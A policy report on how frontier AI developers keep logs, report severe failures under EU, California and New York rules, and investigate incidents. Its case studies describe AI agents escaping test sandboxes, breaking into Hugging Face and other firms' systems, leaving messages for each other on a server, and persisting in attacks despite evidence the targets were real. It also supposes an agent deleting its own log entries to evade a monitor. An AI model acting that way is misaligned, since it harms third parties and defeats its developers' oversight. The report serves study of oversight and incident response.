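AI review is a reasonable way to find passages for people to read. A developer can improve it by using a different model from the one under investigation, automatically labelling each passage with the system that wrote it, and planting known faults to see how many the reviewer finds. Checking whether a transcript is true requires comparing it with a second record, which takes far less work than rereading the text.

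### Keeping, freezing and deleting

Companies already set retention periods for customers' data. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its usage rules. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping complete agent logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation follows, and keeping logs longer from the start where the agent's task or tools make harm more likely. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

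Thirty days would be too short a time to keep logs from tests of dangerous skills. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, so under a 30-day rule the earliest logs would have disappeared more than two weeks before it. At these storage prices, a year seems a sensible minimum for such tests, and longer would be easy to justify.

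Once anyone suspects an incident, the developer should issue a preservation order, an instruction that suspends deletion. The order should name the runs, machines, accounts and dates it covers, and staff on every shift should be able to issue it without waiting for lawyers. They should then copy the logs to storage that the affected systems can't reach, save the checkpoint, and store a hash of the copies outside the company.

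Stopping an attack can destroy evidence, because rebuilding a compromised machine removes both the intruder and whatever the intruder left there. When OpenAI replaced a package server on 6 July, for example, the change wiped the messages agents had been leaving on it. Where possible, staff should disconnect a machine from the network, then copy its disk and memory, and only then rebuild it.

Broad preservation orders reduce the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the incident. In 2025 a New York court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright wanted the evidence. Logs of isolated tests usually contain little personal data, but an agent that breaks into another company may copy that company's customer records into its transcript. Logs of internal use also contain employees' messages.

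European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal duties and legal claims. A developer that keeps logs voluntarily has a weaker case for refusing erasure than one that a statute requires to keep them. A developer can make part of a log unreadable without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the contents, and the contents sit in separate encrypted fields. Staff can clear those fields and add an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies, and the fact and outcome of each decision survive. Anyone can test guesses against the hash of something short, such as a phone number, so the software should add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the contents.

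Incident logs may contain working passwords and instructions for attacks, so access to them needs limits as well. The agent's software should be able to add entries but never read, change or delete them. Researchers should see the logs of runs they work on, and security staff and investigators should see all logs. The system should also record each time someone reads a log. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the first, which limits what a thief could take from it.

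### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. It depends on how someone uses a system, so it will rarely apply to a model being tested in a laboratory. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question. Technical standards may fill some of this gap. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

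For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's Code of Practice has signatories report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. They must keep the information they gather for this purpose for at least five years. This rule preserves the investigation file but does less to ensure that raw logs exist, because a developer that never recorded its agents' network traffic has none to keep. Ezell and colleagues made a similar criticism of a draft of the Code in 2025, noting that the EU hadn't described what information a root-cause analysis should use.

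The California, New York and Illinois laws let developers choose which logs to keep and for how long. They do not require developers to pause deletion after a suspected incident or to keep a second record. General legal rules help a little, since an American court can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but a near miss that harmed nobody may never lead to one. China's rules on deepfakes are more explicit, requiring services to preserve records as well as report illegal content, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

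GovAI proposes that legislators specify the data developers must preserve, which would address this directly. The main difficulty is that agents change quickly, so a list that names tool calls and reasoning may omit new kinds of data that later designs produce. A statute could instead require records from which an outsider can reconstruct a run, and let a regulator update the list of fields.

The law should also cover missing logs. In one of Zhao's examples, a company loses an hour of its permission records while moving them to new storage. An auditor can't tell whether a permission existed, so Zhao treats that question as undecided and reports the lost log as a separate failing. Without the separate finding, a developer with something to hide would gain by losing the log.

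### Finding the gaps before an incident

Logs usually fail without anyone noticing, because nobody needs them on an ordinary day. An inaccurate clock, for example, can put events in the wrong order. In another of Zhao's cases, a person approves an email at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock runs five seconds fast, the email was actually delivered at 10:02:10, a second before the approval. METR had a larger problem at OpenAI, where the transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

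Unanswered alerts are just as common. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had used its stolen credentials for three weeks and consumed model credits worth about $600,000. Staff often saw heavy usage and spurious errors, so they didn't recognise the signs. OpenAI noticed its agents on the internet in May and later conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

A developer can look for these faults with drills that take between a few minutes and a day of staff time.

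| Failure | Drill |
|---|---|
| Gaps | A scripted agent issues 100 known commands, some of them invalid. Staff count how many appear in each record. |
| Resets | Someone restarts a machine in the middle of a run. Staff check that its log survives elsewhere up to the last second. |
| Short retention | Staff request a run from the last day of the retention period, place a preservation order on it, and look for it again a week later. |
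| Unsynchronised clocks | One marked request passes through every system. Staff compare the times recorded. |
| Unanswered alerts | An inspector triggers a harmless alert at night, then looks for a named person's decision and the time they made it. |
| False entries | A tester changes what the harness writes during a run. Staff see whether the comparison with the gateway catches it. |

In the most demanding drill, an inspector picks one hour of a test run several months earlier and gives the logs to an engineer who had no part in the test. The engineer has one day to list what the agent did, which systems it reached, whose credentials it used and who knew about it at the time. If the engineer can't answer a question, the developer should start keeping the records needed to answer it.

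## Reporting a severe failure

After staff preserve an incident's logs, the company must determine whether the law requires a report and, if so, when it is due, who should receive it and what it must contain. The definition of a reportable event matters more than the deadline, because an event outside the definition has no deadline. The EU and the American states define these events very differently.

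### Which events count

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A chatbot encouraging a suicide could therefore qualify, as could an agent shutting down a power station.

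As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require a particular cause as well as a consequence. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four.

| What happens | EU: serious incident? | California and New York: critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Yes | Only after theft of or tampering with the weights, after a loss of control, or in a catastrophe |
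| Someone is injured | Yes, if the harm to health is serious | Any bodily injury, but only after the same events |
| Property damage | Yes, if serious | Only above $1 billion, and only if the model did something on a short list |
| Critical infrastructure fails | Yes, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | Only through the deaths, injuries or damage that follow |
| Breach of fundamental rights | Yes | No |
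| Theft of weights | Not on the Act's list, but the Code of Practice sets a deadline for it | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Only through its consequences | Only if it causes death or bodily injury, or in a catastrophe |
| A model deceives its developer | Only through its consequences | Yes, without any injury, but under strict conditions |

The short list comes from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property at risk of damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a person steals a copy of weights worth several billion dollars, the theft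 therefore doesn't count, because the model did none of these things.

Legislators added the harm condition late. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to the bill that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. SB 53 also leaves "loss of control" undefined, so a company whose agent injures someone could argue that the agent was working badly but still under control.

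Deception is the only category that doesn't require a victim, and it covers only deception of the developer, not of customers or outside evaluators. If an agent in internal use deletes entries from its own log so that a monitor won't stop it, it has deceived its developer to get around the developer's monitoring, which meets part of the definition. But the deletion must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement itself, so one that would rather not report the deletion can call it a harmless shortcut.

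The deception category excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible, since deception in such an evaluation shows that the test worked. The statute applies the exclusion only to deception, though some accounts describe it more broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was testing hacking. If an agent gets out of control during a test and injures somebody, the developer still has to report it.

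SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly. Under them, a theft of weights counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. This definition helps decide which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report. A security engineer could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company may lawfully keep to itself.

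### When the clock starts

In California, the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. For stolen weights, that means discovering the resulting injury as well as the theft. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Because both deadlines depend on what the developer knows, a company that monitors poorly has more time to report than one that monitors well, unless the law also requires it to look for incidents.

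| Law or bill | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
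| | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| | One that poses an imminent danger | 24 hours |
| Representative Moran's bill | Any event on its list, including any theft of weights | 7 days |

California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured or killed someone, and the same is true of most losses of control. In these cases, the 24-hour deadline can apply only if more people are at risk after the first injury or death. If a company learns, before anyone has been hurt, that a thief is about to use its model against a hospital, SB 53 sets no deadline for reporting it.

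A panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom wants to replace California's 15-day reporting deadline with a 48-hour one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, worries about very short deadlines. It warns in its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that a deadline will produce premature, unreliable reports if it assumes the company has already found the root cause.

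That is a good argument against requiring an explanation within 48 hours, but a weak one against requiring a notice. SB 53 doesn't require the first report to identify a root cause, and a developer that can page its security team within half an hour can probably write a four-sentence notice in two days. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an honest early mistake shouldn't put the company in breach.

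### What the company sends, and to whom

In California, developers send a short form with the basic facts to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They can send the 24-hour notice to any authority suited to the incident, such as the police. The penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers.

California doesn't require a follow-up report. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report. A company could report on day 15 that it doesn't yet know how the thief got in, find out on day 20, and never tell the state.

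The EU's process is longer. A signatory of the Code of Practice sends its first report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It has 60 days after resolution to submit a final report, which should include its root cause analysis. Investigations usually follow this order, since staff often know what happened well before they know why.

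Under the Code, the report should also include patterns the developer found in its monitoring that may be connected with the incident, including data on near misses. The authority learns of these near misses only because a more serious incident followed.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's office. The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. This discretion is understandable, because some public reports will be mistaken or malicious. But in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim could report the incident before the developer notices it. If the office did not read that report, it would miss its earliest warning.

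### Summaries of risk from internal use

In California, large frontier developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments removed them from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential.

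SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary has to contain. A company could write that it assessed a model's ability to evade oversight and found the risk acceptable, without mentioning that the model tried twice in February. The summary can also arrive late. If an assessment finishes in early January and the company files quarterly, the state may not hear of it until the end of March.

The channel already exists, though, and is confidential, so it would be a convenient place for incidents too minor to justify an urgent report. The Legislature could require each summary to describe each of the period's near misses in a sentence or two.

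### A theft in March 2027

Larch is a fictional large frontier developer in California. It sells its main model in Europe, New York and Illinois, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On 1 March 2027 its security staff discover that somebody has copied the model's weights. On 15 March the Dutch police tell Larch that the thief used the model to break into the control system of a Rotterdam warehouse, where a moving crane broke a worker's leg.

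By then, the EU, California and New York rules will be in force. Illinois' Act will be too, but many of its duties don't start until 2028, so its entries below apply only if incident reporting starts earlier and the Act's definition matches California's. The table also assumes that Larch takes the full time allowed for its first EU report and resolves the incident on 30 April.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
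|---|---|
| 1 March | Larch discovers the theft. It owes California and New York no incident report. |
| 6 March | EU: first report on the theft (5 days) |
| 15 March | Larch learns of the injury. The theft becomes a critical safety incident. |
| 16 March | California, and possibly Illinois: notice within 24 hours, if other people are in imminent danger |
| 18 March | New York, and possibly Illinois: report within 72 hours of learning of the injury |
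| 30 March | California: report within 15 days. EU: first report on the injury, if Larch treats it as a separate serious incident |
| 3 April | EU: update, four weeks after the first report |
| 29 June | EU: final report, 60 days after resolution |

The EU's AI Office would know about the theft nine days before Larch learned of the injury, and could warn other companies to look for attacks by a model like Larch's. California might not learn of the theft until 29 days after Larch did, unless Larch chose to tell the state earlier or other people were in danger. Moran's bill would require a report by 8 March, but the bill lapses on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

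Some of these deadlines depend on a legal judgement. A broken leg is plainly a bodily injury, but Larch might dispute that the theft "results in" an injury if a criminal's own decisions came between the two. A lawyer might also argue that a theft without a victim falls outside the EU Act's definition of a serious incident, whatever deadline the Code sets. A signatory that waited for these questions to be settled would risk missing a deadline.

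Larch's reporting deadlines don't strictly conflict, though companies complain that such deadlines do, because a full report filed on the earliest date satisfies the later deadlines for the same facts. The burden comes from different definitions and forms, which take up the time of the few people trying to contain the theft. A common form would remove much of this burden. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if the report never goes to California. That provision has had little use because there is no federal reporting statute.

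### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) separates four stages on the way to harm. A hazard is a flaw in a system, such as an unpatched bug in the server that supplies software to a sandbox. The hazard becomes a situation when someone exposes the system to the outside world, for example by letting a capable agent use that server. If the agent escapes the sandbox but a monitor stops it before it reaches anyone else's computers, the incident is a near miss. It is a harm event if the agent copies another company's customer records.

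SB 53's reporting duty mostly begins after the last of these stages, and even then only if the harm is physical or enormous. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, mainly because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. An authority that received these reports could learn about a faulty type of sandbox before anyone is harmed. Without them, it might not learn of the fault until someone is injured, even if several companies had each already found it.

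The Frontier Model Forum would keep near misses, anomalies and false positives out of mandatory reporting because it thinks voluntary channels suit them better. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the data hard to compare. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in what the rules require, but the concern about volume is reasonable.

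The number of reports depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. Suppose a developer's sandbox blocks 200 forbidden connection attempts a day. If each one counted as a near miss, that developer alone would file 73,000 reports a year. At two hours to review each report, the state would need about 80 full-time reviewers. If a near miss were reportable only when the agent got past a barrier the company was relying on, and this happened 12 times a year, the reviews would take 24 hours in total.

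The narrower definition also addresses the complaint about vagueness, since a company should know which barriers it relies on. A false positive wouldn't qualify, because nothing got past a barrier. Urgent near misses, such as an escape that might still be under way, would need a report within days, and the rest could go into the quarterly summaries. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* includes the method of triage (sorting reports by urgency) among the choices California has to make early.

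### Events in training and evaluation

SB 53's duty to report applies before release, but its injury condition excludes most incidents likely to occur then. GovAI recommends explicitly naming incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Governor Newsom took a similar step in September by ordering state agencies to propose how companies could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

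*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be amended to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. The amendment would require companies to monitor these models for signs of a serious incident and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defines these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

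The word "could" is useful because it would cover an attack that failed. But the definition doesn't include a model that tampers with its developer's monitoring, resists being shut down or copies its own weights to another machine. It also might not include an agent that gets into someone else's server and takes over its processors without touching confidential information. An authority would learn something from any of these incidents about whether the developer can control its models.

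The request is also stronger on monitoring than on reporting. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a duty to watch for serious incidents such as break-ins during development. Companies need monitoring to discover incidents, but a statute would still have to require them to tell the state what they found, because a log that only the developer reads won't warn anyone else.

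One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change might help OpenAI keep its lead, because competitors would find the new controls harder to afford. This objection has some force against the monitoring, which takes expensive computing power, but much less against a duty to send a short report when the monitoring finds something. The Legislature could phase in the more expensive controls by company size while asking every frontier developer for reports.

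### Mandatory and voluntary channels

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions. Their framework shows how SB 53 differs from the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share information about risks.

| Dimension | SB 53's incident reports | The Forum's sharing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Inform the state of dangers and hold developers to their duties | Learning among developers |
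| Who reports to whom | Frontier developers and the public, to a state office | Member companies, to one another |
| Type of incident | Safety incidents, and some breaches of security | Vulnerabilities, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities |
| Level of risk | Mostly harm that has already happened | Hazards and anything later |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for others | Voluntary |
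| Anonymity | The state knows who reported, but the report is exempt from public records requests | Information has stayed among the members so far |
| What happens next | State review, possible transfer to other authorities, and a yearly summary | Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. A company will describe a failure more openly to people who want to fix the problem than to people who may fine it. They therefore suggest separate systems where policymakers want both. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

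When reporting is voluntary, the state can't know how many failures go unreported. When KQED wrote in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. Others may have had failures they hadn't disclosed, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Even a company that discloses some incidents may leave others out. According to Mission Local, Reuters later connected OpenAI with an attack on a German website in May that the company hadn't previously disclosed.

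A mandatory channel has the opposite weakness, because staff learn to report only what the definition covers and leave out odd results that may be more informative. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. For frontier models, that could mean a legal duty to report severe failures and escapes, a voluntary channel for weaker signals, and a separate route for victims and employees.

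Reports from several groups can also correct one another. Wei and Heim cite research on aircraft that hit birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied details missing from other people's reports. In an AI incident, the developer has the transcript, the cloud provider has the traffic data, and the victim knows what damage was done.

The Forum asks that taking part in voluntary sharing never trigger a duty to report, because companies would otherwise tell one another less. Sharing should neither create nor remove a duty to report. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Anthropic about an escaped agent. If the escape is reportable, OpenAI should have to report it regardless of that conversation. If anything discussed at the Forum were exempt, companies could avoid reporting incidents to the state by telling their competitors first.

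### Self-incrimination and safe harbours

A severe-failure report may be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and in November California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents, as CalMatters reported. He may well have sued without that account, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first. But a lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that a candid report increases the risk of a lawsuit.

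American companies can't refuse to report by invoking the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, which protects only individuals, but they can still write as little as possible. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects a developer from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends testing such rules to encourage early and candid reports.

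A hypothetical company expects that reporting an escape will expose it to $500,000 in penalties and legal costs. If it stays silent, it expects a 20% chance of being found out, which would cost it $1 million, so the expected cost of silence is $200,000. If the company cared only about money, it would stay silent. It would report if a safe harbour reduced the exposure from reporting to $100,000. Even without a safe harbour, it would report if the chance of discovery rose above 50%, which is one reason inspections and protected whistleblowers matter to a reporting system.

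The scope of the protection is harder to settle. Complete immunity would let a company test a dangerous agent in an insecure sandbox, report the failure and avoid all liability. A narrower version could reduce state penalties for a developer that reports on time, preserves its logs and answers follow-up questions. Victims could still claim for their losses, and a company that concealed facts or deleted evidence would lose the protection. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection it takes to change what AI companies report.

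Kolt and colleagues also propose a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. A developer would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments for as long as it took part in good faith. This would make leaving expensive just after something has gone wrong, when a company most wants to leave. Someone independent would still have to judge good faith, and a deposit large enough to influence OpenAI might keep a start-up out.

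### Who may see the reports

Incident reports can contain trade secrets, working attack methods and the names of victims. SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption also covers employees' reports and the summaries of internal risk. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

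Despite the exemption, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Each transfer may help someone respond, but it also creates another copy that could leak. A developer could reduce the damage from a leak by leaving the technical details of an unpatched flaw out of the first report and showing them to investigators in person.

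Companies can't expect much anonymity from each other or from the press. Only a handful of developers train models above the compute threshold, so the date and a one-line description may be enough to identify the company. California's yearly report must contain only anonymized and aggregated information, so if three developers report four incidents, the state may be able to publish very little that would help anyone learn from them.

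Victims have a stronger claim to know than the public does. If a developer's agent attacks another company, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell that company. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, but that law puts the duty to disclose on the breached company, which may not have noticed the attack. A developer that finds another company's passwords in its agent's transcript can identify the victim in minutes. Requiring the developer to warn that company immediately, before reporting to the state, would take little effort and might let the company change the passwords before anyone used them again.

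Other developers need different information, chiefly how the agent got out and whether they use the same software. The Forum's agreement allows members to share this, since it covers exploitable flaws and permits use for incident response. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that the details of how companies were using the agreement were unclear. The Forum has since claimed that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples or numbers. Developers outside the Forum get nothing through this channel, although the Forum plans to admit more of them. GovAI wants the lessons from incidents shared across the whole industry. An authority could do this by publishing a technical warning that identifies the flaw without naming the company.

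### The reporting offices so far

By December 2026, California's office had a year of experience but little to show the public. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, confirmed that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

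The state doesn't appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. Its first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027. A count of zero could mean either that no qualifying incident occurred or that companies failed to report one. The office could make the figure more useful by also publishing how many internal-risk summaries it received and how many developers sent them, if it can do so without identifying anyone.

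New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The reporting duty starts on 1 January, so there are no reports to count yet. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. This suggests that the EU's rules can prompt a report that California's don't require, but one notification doesn't show how reliably other companies would report.

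California may change its definition soon. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the recommendations Newsom's administration published in November, would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline. They aren't binding and need legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, so unless legislators use an emergency procedure, a company in Larch's position in March will still have 15 days from the first injury to report.

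## Investigating a failure and checking compliance

A severe-failure report gives an authority the basic facts, usually before anyone knows the cause. Someone then has to find the cause, propose a repair and later check whether it worked. The four pre-deployment duties supply most of the material for this work, but existing law largely leaves the developer to decide who investigates and how thoroughly.

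### From the first records to a tested repair

An investigation of an AI agent has seven steps, though investigators often have to go back to an earlier one.

| Step | What investigators do | Which duty supplies the material |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Suspend deletion and copy logs and checkpoints | Logs and provenance; the secure environment keeps the agent away from the copies |
| Build a timeline | Put the agent's actions, the alerts and the staff's decisions in order | Logs; the first report supplies dates to check against them |
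| Identify the models | Match each run to a checkpoint | Provenance |
| Reproduce the behaviour | Run the same checkpoint on the same task | Provenance for the model and task; the secure environment for a safe place to run them |
| Test rival causes | Change one condition at a time | Logs for the starting point; provenance for the training data and rewards |
| Propose fixes | Match each cause to a change, an owner and a date | Reports, which pass the plan to the authority |
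| Confirm the fixes | Repeat the failed test on the current system | The secure environment for the test; logs and follow-up reports for the result |

Anthropic went through most of these steps after Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's September 2026 account covers four incidents, one more than the company had disclosed in July.

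The first search missed a break-in from January. An AI agent had gone through about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which the models could reach the internet. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. Anthropic could not have made the second search if it had preserved only the logs that seemed relevant in July.

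The four models included an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. That checkpoint was trained on a significantly different mix of environments, so findings about it may not apply to current models.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the behaviour by restarting models partway through the original transcripts and letting them continue. An internal research model had originally stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In most of the reruns it kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

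Investigators can use the same method to separate rival causes. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If this was an honest mistake, clearer evidence to the contrary should have made it stop, so investigators edited the transcript to add some. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It revised that description and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

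Investigators can also make the opposite error. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a harmful action doesn't prove a model is misaligned. Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Making models better at recognising the real internet would have done little to correct this fault.

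Anthropic then searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause there. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained examples, but the examples didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding the habit. The open internet connection fits the usual definition of a root cause, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened without it. But closing the connection would leave the model just as reckless, so an investigator should record both faults.

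The last step needs enough runs to be convincing. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. At a 30% rate, a developer that ran the scenario only three times would have a 34% chance (0.7^3) of seeing no severely harmful action. Anthropic is also cautious about the improvement itself. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was correct this time.

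Outsiders should test the repairs too. According to METR's publications list, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. They published the results in October, two months after OpenAI promised stronger monitoring.

### What METR and GovAI propose

METR published its criteria for independent investigations on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they should trace the behaviour back through training, for example to reinforcement-learning runs that encouraged it, and judge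 whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably remove the cause.

Investigating a failure requires a lot of access. Investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data and learn how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

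Ablation gives the most direct evidence of a cause in training, but it can be very expensive. In Mini's case the company repeated only a short stretch of one run, but to remove documents from a base model's training text, a developer might have to repeat almost all of the training. Investigators would probably have to try that on a smaller model and hope the result carries over.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic's two accounts show why early findings should be labelled provisional.

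GovAI proposes mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't require such investigations, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other. Legislators would have to define "sufficiently serious". One workable trigger is any case where an agent enters a third party's systems without permission, whatever the damage. The Hugging Face intrusion and all four of Anthropic's incidents would qualify.

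GovAI also wants developers to write plans for fixing failures, and wants follow-up checks that they carry out those plans. A plan is easiest to check if every repair has a deadline and a test that the old system failed. If the developer retires the model, the same test should be run on its successor. Otherwise the developer could end the matter by releasing an update, without showing that it fixed the failure.

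### Who should lead

| Leader | Access | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | None | Deepest knowledge of its own systems | Can start at once | Complete, including the power to leave things out |
| An outside team on the developer's terms | Whatever the agreement allows | Partial | High, but few people have it | Weeks or months | Whatever the agreement allows |
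| A regulator | Whatever the law allows | Independent of the company, but not of its own rules | Often has to hire it | Slower, especially if the company objects | Limited by confidentiality rules |
| A standing board | Strong, if legislators give it legal powers | Strongest | Has to build it up | Slow for final findings | Strong, if legislators provide for it |

Developers have to do the first part of any investigation, because only they can preserve the records in time. Anthropic's public correction of its July account is one reason to let them continue investigating. However, OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters made it public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

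An outside team can correct for this only as far as its agreement with the developer allows. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must consent to an extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

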